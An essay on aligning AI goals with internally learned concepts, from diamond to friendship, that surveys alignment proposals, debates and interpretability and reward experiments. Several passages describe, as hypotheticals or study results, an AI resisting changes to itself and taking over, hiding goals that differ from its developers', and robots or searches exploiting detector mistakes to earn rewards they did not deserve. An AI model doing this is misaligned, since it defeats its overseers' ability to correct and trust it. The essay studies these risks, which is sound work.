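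Eventually the AI understands its own training. If it mainly wants diamonds by then, it will resist any change to itself that would lead to fewer of them. In Turner's story, it then takes over the world and kills everyone. He allows this because the exercise tests only whether the AI ends up making diamonds.

In this plan, nobody has to define diamond or even find the concept inside the network. The AI steers towards typical diamonds, and Turner argued that people also come to want diamonds without an exact definition. He was less sure how to guarantee that the AI forms the concept and that the rewards make it a goal. He also wondered whether wanting to be "near" diamonds would still make sense to an AI that had thought it was a robot and then learned it was running on a server farm.

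### Choosing a goal or training one

In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd grouped Byrnes's and Wentworth's proposals with a third, in which people give goals in plain language to agents built on language models. In all three, the AI first learns about the world by whatever method works best, and people then choose its goals from the concepts it has learned. Herd compared this to explaining kindness to an alien. You could show it many kind acts, but it might learn a related idea that differs from kindness in an important way. If you could read its mind, you could say "that!" when it was thinking about kindness.

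Part of Herd's argument is that prediction gives an AI more information to learn from than reward does. A reward is a single number for how well things went, while learning by prediction compares the AI's guess with everything that happened. Prediction should therefore produce richer concepts, and choosing one of them as the goal should be more reliable than building a goal out of rewarded examples. The approach requires developers to pause training when the AI understands enough but isn't yet dangerous. Herd thought they probably could, because networks learn at a fairly predictable rate.

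Turner's plan also uses a concept that the AI has already learned, but the rewards determine which one. Developers don't have to find the concept themselves, but they may never notice if training attaches the goal to "gem" instead of "diamond". One commenter suggested that reward training in general may work by selecting from what a network already knows. If so, the main advantage of Herd's approach is that people can check which concept they have chosen before the AI acts on it.

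### Some diamonds, or as many as possible?

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, doubted that Turner's AI would end up wanting diamonds. He argued that a robot that only has to walk up to diamonds would never learn to think much. Once its tasks required thinking, the rewards would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner replied that his tasks already included chess and mazes, and that he expected the AI to have other goals too.

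Soares also predicted that the desire for diamonds would break up into desires for glittering things, for stones cut in certain styles and for being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these desires would replace a desire for diamonds instead of existing alongside it. He agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably prevent it.

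Soares and Turner disagreed most about what would happen when the AI reflected on its conflicting goals. Soares gave the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but the person may still decide to stop after thinking it over. An AI could likewise decide against a goal that dominated during training. Turner answered that the AI's desire for diamonds would influence its reflection and count heavily against adopting any set of goals that led to no diamonds.

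One commenter defended Turner with an analogy to evolution. Evolution gave people desires for sex and for their children's safety instead of one desire to spread their genes, yet people still have children. Another commenter replied that people tend to have fewer children as education and income rise.

Soares and Turner partly disagreed about what the task was. MIRI had asked for an AI that definitely maximises diamond, in order to learn how to aim a mind at any chosen target. Soares thought that a plan which happened to produce some diamonds would teach very little about how to do this. Turner had never claimed to be building a maximiser, and he thought maximisation was a bad problem to study because minds don't naturally pursue a single quantity. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for image recognition, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the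 finished network works.

Turner's case is fairly strong for an AI that only has to make some diamonds, because a desire for diamonds can survive alongside other desires. But his answer about reflection assumes that the AI already has a strong desire for diamonds to exist. The training mostly rewards being near a diamond, and an AI that wanted only to be near one would do just as well on most of the tasks. Such an AI could take over the world and still make only one diamond, because one would be enough to stay near.

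### Byrnes's doubts about his own plan

Byrnes called his plan mediocre from the start and listed several ways it could fail, besides the risk of finding the wrong concept:

- The AI might become able to resist the edit before it had learned the concept.
- A real AI probably couldn't work out every useful step from a single value, so it would also come to value things like keeping a to-do list. It might later pursue those for their own sake.
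- As the AI learned more, the ideas that make up the concept might come apart, leaving it to decide which of them to care about.
- No person or animal has ever had motives like these, so nobody has any experience of how such a mind behaves.

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes writes that the plan has severe, possibly unsolvable problems. He particularly dislikes how it conflicts with an AI that keeps learning and meeting unfamiliar situations. His other main idea is to give the AI a reward function inspired by human social instincts, but he thinks that has severe problems too.

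He now sees the two plans as points on a spectrum. If rewards keep reshaping an AI's desires, the AI will learn to exploit any mistake in the reward function, but if developers stop the reshaping early, the AI's goals will depend on concepts that it keeps revising. For 2026, he planned to keep working on how concepts should extend to new cases, starting from the foundations of ethics if necessary. He also wanted to work out what an AI with human-like social instincts would do. Ideally, this work would lead to draft code for reward functions and training environments, or to a proof that no solution exists.

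The concept of diamond is much more precise than that of human flourishing, so it should hold up better when an AI revises its concepts. But Byrnes says he knows of no concept that is precise, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other dangerous AI systems. Diamond meets only the requirement of precision.

### Why a good detector can be a bad target

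An AI that pursues diamonds needs some way to judge which plans lead to them. A detector that sorts ordinary stones well can still misjudge plans, because a search for the highest-scoring plan tends to find the detector's mistakes, as happens with adversarial images.

Suppose a detector gives each object this score:

score = 10 × diamond + 2 × sparkle

Here "diamond" is 1 for a diamond and 0 for anything else, and "sparkle" runs from 0 to 3 in the photographs used for testing. Diamonds score between 10 and 16 and everything else between 0 and 6, so a cut-off of 8 sorts every photograph correctly. Suppose a robot must then fill a display case with whatever scores highest. Under a spotlight, a diamond reaches a sparkle of 5 and scores 20, but a mirror ball reaches a sparkle of 12 and scores 24, so the robot chooses the mirror ball.

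The amount of searching also matters. Suppose that one plan in a million fools the detector so badly that it outscores every plan with a real diamond. If the AI considers plans at random and picks the best, its chance of being fooled depends on how many it considers:

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one fools the detector |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

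Researchers who tested the detector on 10,000 random plans would probably find no mistakes, but an AI that searched through ten million plans would almost certainly choose one that the detector misjudges.

Byrnes and Turner have a partial answer. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a circle of white paper to the ceiling and arrange to believe it was the moon, because they would know while considering the plan that the circle was paper. Similarly, an AI that judges plans by its own concept of diamond would reject a plan to fool its future self with mirrors. This is a good reason to attach the goal to the AI's concept of what is really there rather than to the reading it expects from a camera.

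It doesn't help when the concept is wrong. One commenter told Byrnes that people who can't tell a real smile from a forced one will, in practice, work for smiles. If an AI's concept of diamond includes moissanite, the AI will have no reason to reject a plan to make moissanite. Turner accepts that an AI could also choose such plans by accident, but he expects this to be rare. His expectation seems reasonable for an AI that compares ten plans, as Shah imagined, but much less so for one that compares millions.

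### Moving the cheese inside a network

The closest early experiment to Wentworth's proposal used a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. The distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes split predicted its choice correctly 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese".

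About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. To check that the network used these grids, the researchers replaced their values with values from the same grids in other mazes. At the point where the routes split, this changed the network's most likely move in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

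They then removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to each square by raising one number, out of 32,768, at the matching spot on one grid. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to each step of the direct route. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, the mouse has less than a 3% chance of following a ten-step route exactly, though it may still arrive by a less direct one.

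Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. This is a problem for anyone who wants to redirect an AI by editing its concept of diamond, because the AI may have more than one copy of that concept.

The edits also seem to have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, not its goal. That is like convincing a robot that the diamond is in the kitchen, whereas Wentworth wants to take a robot that looks for gold and make it look for diamonds. The experiment is good evidence that an internal feature can steer behaviour, but weaker evidence that developers can replace one goal with another.

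### Asking a model whether the job is done

Developers can also use a model's concepts as a target without looking inside the model. They show a multimodal model a video of a robot at work, ask whether the robot has finished the task, and use the answer as the robot's reward. Here the pointer is an ordinary sentence, such as "the diamond is in the box".

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when a robot has to assemble a nut. The model often labeled the task a success before the robot had finished. The rewards kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task. It had learned to produce whatever the model wrongly labeled a success, much as the robot with the display case settled on a mirror ball.

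The mistakes can be surprisingly basic. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data and designed to judge a robot's progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to another robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. The model surely had usable concepts of drawers and towels, and the paper's other tests found that models like it can provide useful rewards. But undeserved rewards do more damage in training than in a one-off test, because the robot learns to repeat whatever earned them.

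### Using internal features as rewards

Several experiments from 2026 take the reward from a model's activations instead of its answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a simple formula:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the usual reward, s is a detector's score for how strongly an answer expresses some concept, and λ sets how much that score counts. A minus sign in the formula discourages the concept, while a plus sign makes the concept part of what the model is trained to produce.

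To test this and several other methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted unwanted traits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B by altering the training data for 5% of the prompts. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the model did in half of its answers to one set of test questions. Subtracting the concept's score during training greatly reduced the planted traits. The same formula worked well against formatting habits such as bold text and emoji, but how well it worked depended a lot on which detector supplied the score.

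Developers can also use an internal concept to clarify a goal when the labels are ambiguous. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on pictures that always showed water birds over water and land birds over land, so the labels fit "water bird" and "water" equally well. They added a penalty whenever the classifier's answer depended on its internal concept of the background. The classifier then did about as well as possible even on the hardest combinations of bird and background. The same approach might work if every diamond in the training pictures were in an engagement ring, but developers would first have to notice the problem and find the network's concept of a ring. Training a network against a concept detector can also make the detector less reliable.

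Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, came closer to making a concept a goal. They wanted the language model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, which are expensive to check. Their system works like this:

1. Probes pick out factual claims in the model's answer and flag the ones that are probably false.
2. The model decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim.
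3. Other probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model and estimate whether the response has dealt with the error.
4. The model's reward is that estimate multiplied by ratings for clarity and for staying on topic.

The full system cut false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from fixing or withdrawing them, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reward training, the original model cut false claims by roughly 31%, so the rewards helped but account for much less than the full 58%.

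The model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Using probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a stronger model check every response with web searches. That stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it made could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

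Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still work when a system searches harder for a high score. They had the original model write up to 256 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best. The more responses the model wrote, the more often the chosen one dealt with the error. With 256 responses, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than the model's own ratings. The probes didn't fail as targets when choosing among a few hundred candidates, but the researchers accept that a model could learn to fool the probes if training continued for longer.

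## Why might friendship be harder to match than diamond?

Every plan for turning an internal concept into a goal assumes that the AI has the concept, or something close to it. That assumption seems reasonable for diamond, because its crystal lattice affects so many things that an AI might need to predict. It seems less reasonable for friendship, and a 2024 exchange between Wentworth and Yudkowsky helps explain why.

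Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, tried to find a single belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI. His best guess was the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thought was probably true and Yudkowsky basically rejected. He quoted MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky also predicted there that hardly anything inside GPT-3, an early language model, would translate into human thoughts even if people could read it.

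In a much milder reply, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to match ours to some extent for concepts used only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected a poorer match for actions and affordances, which are the things an agent can do with an object. He expected the poorest match for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of the mind that holds them. For a diamond, "carbon crystal" helps predict what the stone will do, "wearable" is an affordance that means little to a robot without fingers, and "beautiful" is a reflective concept that depends on who is looking.

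The commenter Martin Randall pointed out how far this is from the 2022 statement. Yudkowsky didn't say that he had changed his mind, though he had never been very happy with the list. Other commenters thought the 2022 statement was mainly about how an AI thinks, so an AI could have recognisable concepts of diamonds and people but plan with them in ways unlike anything in a human mind. Someone who used to work at MIRI remembered Yudkowsky as the more optimistic of the two of them about diamond, because he thought an AI wouldn't lose a concept as stable as carbon atoms in a diamond. Either way, the 2024 version is more useful because it predicts where matching will be difficult.

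### If human concepts don't translate

Wentworth described what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed badly. In his extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal terms would be too long to fit inside the AI. If people then built goal-directed AI systems far more powerful than themselves, several hopes would fail together:

- Nobody could give the AI human values, or get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the words meant.
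- An AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something cheaper that fitted it.
- Researchers who looked inside the AI would find only rough correlations that failed in new situations, however good their tools were.
- The AI couldn't be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, unless corrigibility happened to be a concept that even a very alien mind would share.

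A capable AI would also realise that its goals were bound to differ from ours, which would give it a reason to hide its own. Wentworth thought a 99% chance of doom was reasonable in such a world. He put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about concepts at about 10–20%.

He admitted that the extreme case was oversimplified. More realistically, the translation would fit but be long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the AI. This is one fairly clear way friendship could be harder to match than diamond. Translating "diamond" might take little more than six protons and four bonds, while translating "friendship" might take much of a model of a human being.

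Yudkowsky also worried that current methods can't reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, even with a good translation. He suspected this was his larger disagreement with Wentworth, who doubted it because he didn't expect ordinary training to reliably aim an AI either. This problem affects diamond as much as friendship, so it can't explain why friendship might be harder to match.

### In the environment or in the judge?

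Yudkowsky's reply suggests testing whether a concept is reflective by checking if any step in deciding what falls under it depends on the judge's own makeup instead of facts about the surroundings. He thinks most people miss these steps because they treat the concept's boundary as part of the world, so a joke seems to be funny in the same way that a stone is hard.

His example was the concept "easy to understand". Ease depends on effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or by whether it can predict them at all. But he acknowledged that the concept might be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI.

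A commenter called kave offered more test cases, classing "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, but not apple, gluon (the particle that binds quarks together) or marriage. Randall disagreed about marriage. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say a couple were never married, while Randall would say they were.

Marriage is probably a mixed case. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, sorts concepts by what can show them to be right or wrong, which may be the physical and social world, how a community uses words, or one person's experience. He lists marital status among the terms that laws and social conventions define. Most questions about who is married can therefore be settled by checking a register, and everyone who checks it gets the same answer. Randall's couple are hard to classify because whether they are married depends on which authority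 the judge accepts.

Nobody keeps a register of friendships. The boundary depends on at least four things, and each is partly in the environment and partly in the judge:

| What friendship depends on | What an outsider could observe | What is left to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human needs | People seek company and help | Whether someone who is merely useful counts as a friend |
| Emotions | Signs of affection, and perhaps the brain activity behind them | How much affection is enough |
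| Reciprocity | Who helps whom, and how often | How one-sided a friendship can become before it stops being one |
| Custom | What people in a particular place expect of their friends | Whose customs apply when the friends come from different places |

An AI could learn everything in the middle column by observation. Ana's affection for Ben is inside Ana, but Ana is part of the AI's environment, just as a diamond is. "Are Ana and Ben friends?" is therefore less reflective than it looks. The questions in the last column create the difficulty because people often settle them by consulting their own reactions, for example by imagining how hurt they would be if a friend treated them that way. An AI may have no such reactions.

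kave pointed out that any reflective concept can be restated as a fact about the speaker. "Easy to understand" becomes "easy for a typical adult to understand", which an AI could learn like anything else. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI couldn't learn such concepts at all, but it doesn't make them cheap. The AI has to model the adult, while the adult only has to try to understand the thing and see how it goes.

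Wentworth agreed with Yudkowsky that human values are heavily reflective. People care about experiences such as happiness and pain, and they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that minimises the amount of blue stuff in the universe has a goal that refers to the robot only if part of it is blue. Friendship involves both people's experiences and their control over their futures. An AI that drugged two strangers into adoring each other and exchanging favours would satisfy most of the middle column, but few people would want friendships made this way.

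Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that awe and laughter are natural categories only for minds designed like ours. An AI might form concepts of them without any idea of how they feel. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the related point that nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without already having chess, because the concept is useful only for playing the game. Friendship may be a similar concept, useful to creatures that need one another but not to a machine. But a spectator also needs the concept of a pawn to predict a chess player's next move, and an AI may likewise need the concept of friendship to predict what people do.

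### Would predicting people be enough?

Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, applied the spectator's argument to human values in general. An AI that predicts people, or anything closely tied to what people do, has to predict behaviour that depends on their values. People pursue goals consistently enough that representing those goals saves a lot of computation. Bushnaq therefore expected capable predictors to represent human values fairly explicitly. With less confidence, he also expected them to represent what people would come to value after more reflection, much as he could guess what a young cousin would care about as an adult.

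Friendship seems to fit this argument well. Suppose Ana spends a Saturday carrying Ben's furniture without pay, keeps his secrets and drives three hours to his birthday party. A predictor could learn each behavior separately, but a single variable for friendship would help predict all of them. In Wentworth's theory, friendship is a rough natural latent. A reader could probably tell from either of two separate months of their messages that Ana and Ben are friends, and their friendship would explain much of what the two months have in common. It wouldn't explain everything, since they may also share an employer or a football team.

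A commenter called xpym objected that people's actions often conflict with the values they profess. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent both the values people profess and the ones they act on, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. Similarly, it's easier to predict students' mistakes on a maths problem if you know the right answer. xpym accepted this but doubted that either set of values was coherent enough to extend to circumstances far from ordinary life. Bushnaq's argument seems strong as an account of what an AI will know about people, but xpym's remaining objection is about how to use that knowledge in situations where people have no clear views of their own.

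Wentworth, arguing against his own view, gave an example of prediction without human concepts. An AI that modeled the whole world as quantum fields could do well in an exam by simulating the grader and choosing the answers the grader would mark correct, without ever reasoning in the terms of the questions. Ozzie Gooen asked why this would matter if the AI behaved just as well as one that does understand. Wentworth answered that the AI's goal would still be written in its own terms. If people told it to improve a company in ways they would accept, its ideas of "company" and "accept" might be very different from theirs in unfamiliar situations.

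A commenter called dxu explained that this would become dangerous when no real people are there to approve or object. Their reactions keep the AI's predictions accurate, and without them it has to rely on whatever stand-in for human approval it learned. Suppose an AI learns to introduce people who will become friends, and asks them a year later how it went. Their answers will reveal its mistakes. If it then designs a city for people who haven't been born, it can't ask them anything, and a flaw in its idea of friendship could affect the whole city.

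No real machine would have enough computing power to simulate people as quantum fields, so the example isn't strong evidence about AI systems that people might build. But dxu's point applies to any AI that learned a concept from people's reactions and then has to use it without those reactions.

David Jilk, another commenter, argued that a truly alien AI would be much less dangerous than Wentworth's story suggests. If it shared no concepts with people, it couldn't read their physics books and would have to rediscover science by experiment, perhaps over decades. It would also be bad at manipulating people, who could unplug it in the meantime. Jilk's argument is a fairly good reason to think that an AI able to outwit us will have some concept of friendship, if only because the concept is useful for getting people to do things.

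### Knowing about friendship without having friends

Much of this dispute comes from conflating the claim that AI systems will represent human friendship with the claim that they will have something like it themselves. Bushnaq's argument supports the first claim, while many of Yudkowsky's doubts are about the second. Both could be right, because an AI may represent what people call friendship without using any such category in its own dealings.

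Yudkowsky had distinguished empathy from sympathy years earlier in *Sympathetic Minds*. A human brain is too complicated for another person to work out from scratch, so people predict each other by putting their own brains into a similar state, which he calls empathy. With sympathy, people also feel good when a friend smiles and bad when a friend is hurt. He suggests that sympathy may have begun with care for relatives and then spread to allies who traded favours, since someone who shares a friend's feelings will help in many situations without needing a separate instinct for each.

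A machine could instead build a separate model of a person, as it would of the weather, and leave its own state unchanged. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants only paperclips but isn't yet powerful enough to ignore people. It would learn what makes them trust it, and might display a smile when that helped. Yudkowsky thought that people might trade with unsympathetic aliens, and even sign treaties that the aliens kept for fear of reprisal, but would never be friends with them.

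The AI researcher Vojta Kovarik gave a more everyday example, in which a four-year-old may think that the government does bad things because it is full of evil people, and that the solution is to replace them with good ones. An adult can follow this reasoning without using it to understand politics. Kovarik rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, but he expects powerful AI systems to understand people in the way the adult understands the child. He distinguishes an AI that can predict how people would rate an outcome from one that chooses outcomes because people would rate them highly.

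It is much easier to train an AI to predict how friends behave than to care about them. MIRI's list argues that an AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, which training can then correct. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training example but leads to terrible results in other situations. An AI that perfectly predicts how Ana will treat Ben gets no error signal for not caring about her.

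For some purposes, developers might only need the AI to have a model of human friendship. An AI could presumably protect people's friendships without having any friends, just as a machine can guard a diamond without being made of carbon. The AI's lack of its own category of friendship matters more if developers are relying on it to be our friend, or to treat people well because it feels something like what they feel.

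### How much difference is too much?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the same worry applied to any two people. His idea of "be helpful" isn't exactly Yudkowsky's, so he asked whether the difference would be just as disastrous if one of them had enough power over the other. A commenter replied that people at least have similar brains. A person may think about a task in terms of willpower, where an AI might think about electricity or computing time. Kokotajlo concluded that the difference was a matter of degree and asked how much difference would be too much, but the replies didn't give a threshold.

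A small difference between a person's concept and an AI's could matter a great deal. In Herd's story about teaching kindness to an alien, the alien might learn something closer to "charity", with a negative connotation. Nearly all examples of people helping others fit both concepts, because most show someone who has more giving to someone who has less. But only charity requires someone to be in need, so an alien that set out to increase charity in the world could begin by making people poor.

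Herd was more optimistic about teaching an AI "carbon atoms in diamond" than "kindness". He doubted that even "human" was a natural category, since people mean different things by it and few are sure exactly what they mean. He thought "thinking being", treated as a matter of degree, was a better candidate.

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the AI does with the concept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that if an AI's long-term goals are even slightly wrong, pursuing them forcefully enough could leave a world that people would consider almost worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power, and that such systems can tolerate more error. An image classifier can be useful without agreeing with people about every picture of a cat. An AI that has to avoid breaking up friendships needs to recognise the ordinary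 ones, while an AI that fills the world with as much friendship as possible needs to classify almost every case correctly. This seems to be the best available answer to Kokotajlo, though Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

### What learning from human text changes

A language model is trained on a lot of text about friends, including novels, letters and requests for advice, so Wentworth's extreme case, where no translation between human and AI concepts works, describes it poorly. That case is mostly a worry for other systems, such as an AI trained only on physics simulations or only on games against copies of itself.

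*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes as partly correct the idea that learning a human language automatically means learning its categories. One plausible reason, given by a commenter on Wentworth's post, is that a model predicting a huge amount of English needs a reliable way to get from its internal concepts to English words, and the simplest way may be to have concepts similar to an English speaker's. MIRI's list includes the objection that words show only the surface of human thought. That is a bigger problem for friendship than for diamond, because chemists have written down nearly everything they use to identify a diamond, while few people could write down everything that makes them trust a friend.

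Learning from text may also affect an AI's motives. Carlsmith argues that language models have to learn the concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers try to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't make genetic fitness a human goal in this way, because people had no concept of it until recently. Knowing what honesty means doesn't make anyone honest, as Carlsmith says, but a concept that already exists is more likely to become part of a motive. He still expects the motives of AI systems built with current methods to be somewhat alien.

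Davidad and Alfour (2026), in *Dialogue*, disagree about whether language models have grasped a natural concept of goodness. Davidad believes they did so sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, having previously only mirrored human values, although he accepts that they often deceive their users. He thinks the most efficient way for models to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. Alfour thinks that no human or machine has found such a concept of goodness, and that models learn people's understanding of good more easily than they learn what is good. If a natural concept existed, he would expect it to have settled some lasting moral disputes by now. Davidad compares goodness to integration in mathematics, since people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

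Their disagreement matters less for friendship than for goodness. If people's understanding of goodness is badly wrong, an AI that learns it perfectly will be wrong too. People can be wrong about a particular friend, who may turn out to be after their money, but it's hard to see how everyone could be wrong about what friendship is, so a good model of the human concept may be all an AI needs to learn.

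Text helps least with cases that people have never had to decide. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI will probably have options that nobody could have dreamed of, and that human concepts will fit them awkwardly at best. He can't give a real example of something nobody could have dreamed of, but copying a person is a step in that direction. An AI that discovers a strange new form of carbon can count the bonds to help decide whether it is diamond. But if it makes two copies of Ana, it can't measure which of them is still Ben's friend, and Ben may not know either.

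## What do measurements show about abstract and social concepts?

People don't all have the same concept of friendship, so no AI can match everyone's. To judge how well AI systems match human concepts such as friendship and justice, it helps to know how well people match one another. If two people agree much less about friendship than about diamond, an AI that disagrees with both of them about friendship could still have a concept within the human range.

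### Do people agree less about abstract words?

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 words. They used ratings to map how each person related the words to one another, and recorded the brain activity each word evoked. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, the words were Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", and included social and emotional concepts. The more abstract a word was, the more the participants differed in both their ratings and their brain activity.

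Simpler tests give similar results. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* (2023), a consensus paper, reports that people agree more about the properties of "dog" and "pizza" than about those of "intelligence" and "justice". This may be because abstract words tend to have more meanings, so two people may be thinking of different ones.

In a larger set of brain scans, by contrast, patterns of activity were more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, scanned people while they rated how familiar 806 nouns were. They found this difference in all three of their experiments, which had 44, 44 and 23 participants. In one network of brain regions, the correlations between a noun's concreteness and the consistency of its activity pattern across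 people were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The result held when the researchers accounted for word frequency, word length and the age at which people learn the words.

Mazurchuk and colleagues think that abstract concepts also come from experience, but more from social and emotional experience than from sight and touch. Nearly everyone has been let down by someone, so there is no obvious reason for "betrayal" to vary more between people than "hammer".

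Brain patterns are hard to interpret, whether they match or differ between people. Botch and Finn, in *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals*, point out that low similarity between people means little unless each person's pattern is stable. If Ana's response to "justice" changes every time she hears it, it won't match Ben's, even if they agree about justice. In 45 people who listened to stories, the patterns for concrete concepts were distinctive enough to help identify the listener, which suggests that people also differ reliably on concrete words. Conversely, two people with identical brain activity for "justice" could still disagree about what is just.

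How people use words is more relevant to AI. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* built a separate model of word meanings for each of 500 Reddit users, using 3.8 to 32.3 million words of each person's posts. Meanings differed significantly from user to user. A word's concreteness, the variety of contexts it appears in, and how social its meaning is each explained part of the difference. So people probably disagree somewhat more about abstract words when they rate or describe them, but abstractness is only one of several causes.

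### How many versions of "penguin" are there?

People have several different concepts of even common animals. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues gave each of 1,799 Americans one word, either an animal or the name of a US politician. Each person answered 36 questions twice, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing.

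A program then grouped people whose answers were similar, adding a group only when doing so fit the answers much better. It accounted for how often people contradict themselves, so a few stray answers weren't enough to create a new group. With roughly 90 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

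A sample of 90 people will miss rare versions. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. Its basic form is:

total ≈ observed + (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of versions that only one person holds, and f₂ is the number that exactly two people hold. If many versions are held by only one person, the sample has probably missed others. Suppose 100 people hold ten versions of "penguin", four of them held by one person each and two by two people each. The formula adds 0.99 × 16 / 4, or about four, for a total of about 14. With a refined form of this method, the researchers concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population.

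In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the numbers were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

People also failed to notice how much they differed. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many actually did. Most believed they were in the majority even when hardly anyone else gave the same answer.

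These versions reflect differences in what people know or feel about a thing, not necessarily in what they count as one. People who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would still point to the same birds at the zoo. The politicians' names had more versions than the animals did, even though a name like "Abraham Lincoln" refers to one man. By the same measure, "diamond" would probably have many versions too, since one person thinks first of engagement rings and another of drill bits, though both would accept a chemist's verdict on a doubtful stone. Friendship has no comparable test, so a difference in what people associate with the word is more likely to become a difference in whom they count as a friend.

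Words may reduce these differences. *Mind Melds* (2024) found that verbal labels make people's representations more alike. For example, people may each sort colours differently by eye, but they will put all the blues together if they sort by name. A language model learns from the same labels, so it has a source of agreement with people that a model trained only on physics would lack.

### Which meanings match best across languages?

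If physical things had the most natural concepts, words like "water" and "feather" would mean much the same in every language, while words for human inventions would vary. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, using 1,010 meanings in 41 languages and each language's Wikipedia.

For each language, a program learned to represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. The researchers then found the 100 nearest neighbours of each English word. For "beautiful", the closest were "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. In French, the translations of these words had similarities of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". The alignment score is the correlation between the English and French similarities, averaged with the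 correlation obtained by starting from the French word's neighbours.

| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time and close relatives | 0.49–0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

The highest possible alignment score is 1, but two different collections of English text averaged only 0.53 with each other. By that standard, "daughter" and "week" translate about as well as we could expect, and "dog" translates fairly well. Natural kinds scored lower than numbers and family relations, and "sad" scored higher than "water". Across all the meanings, concreteness had no significant effect on alignment.

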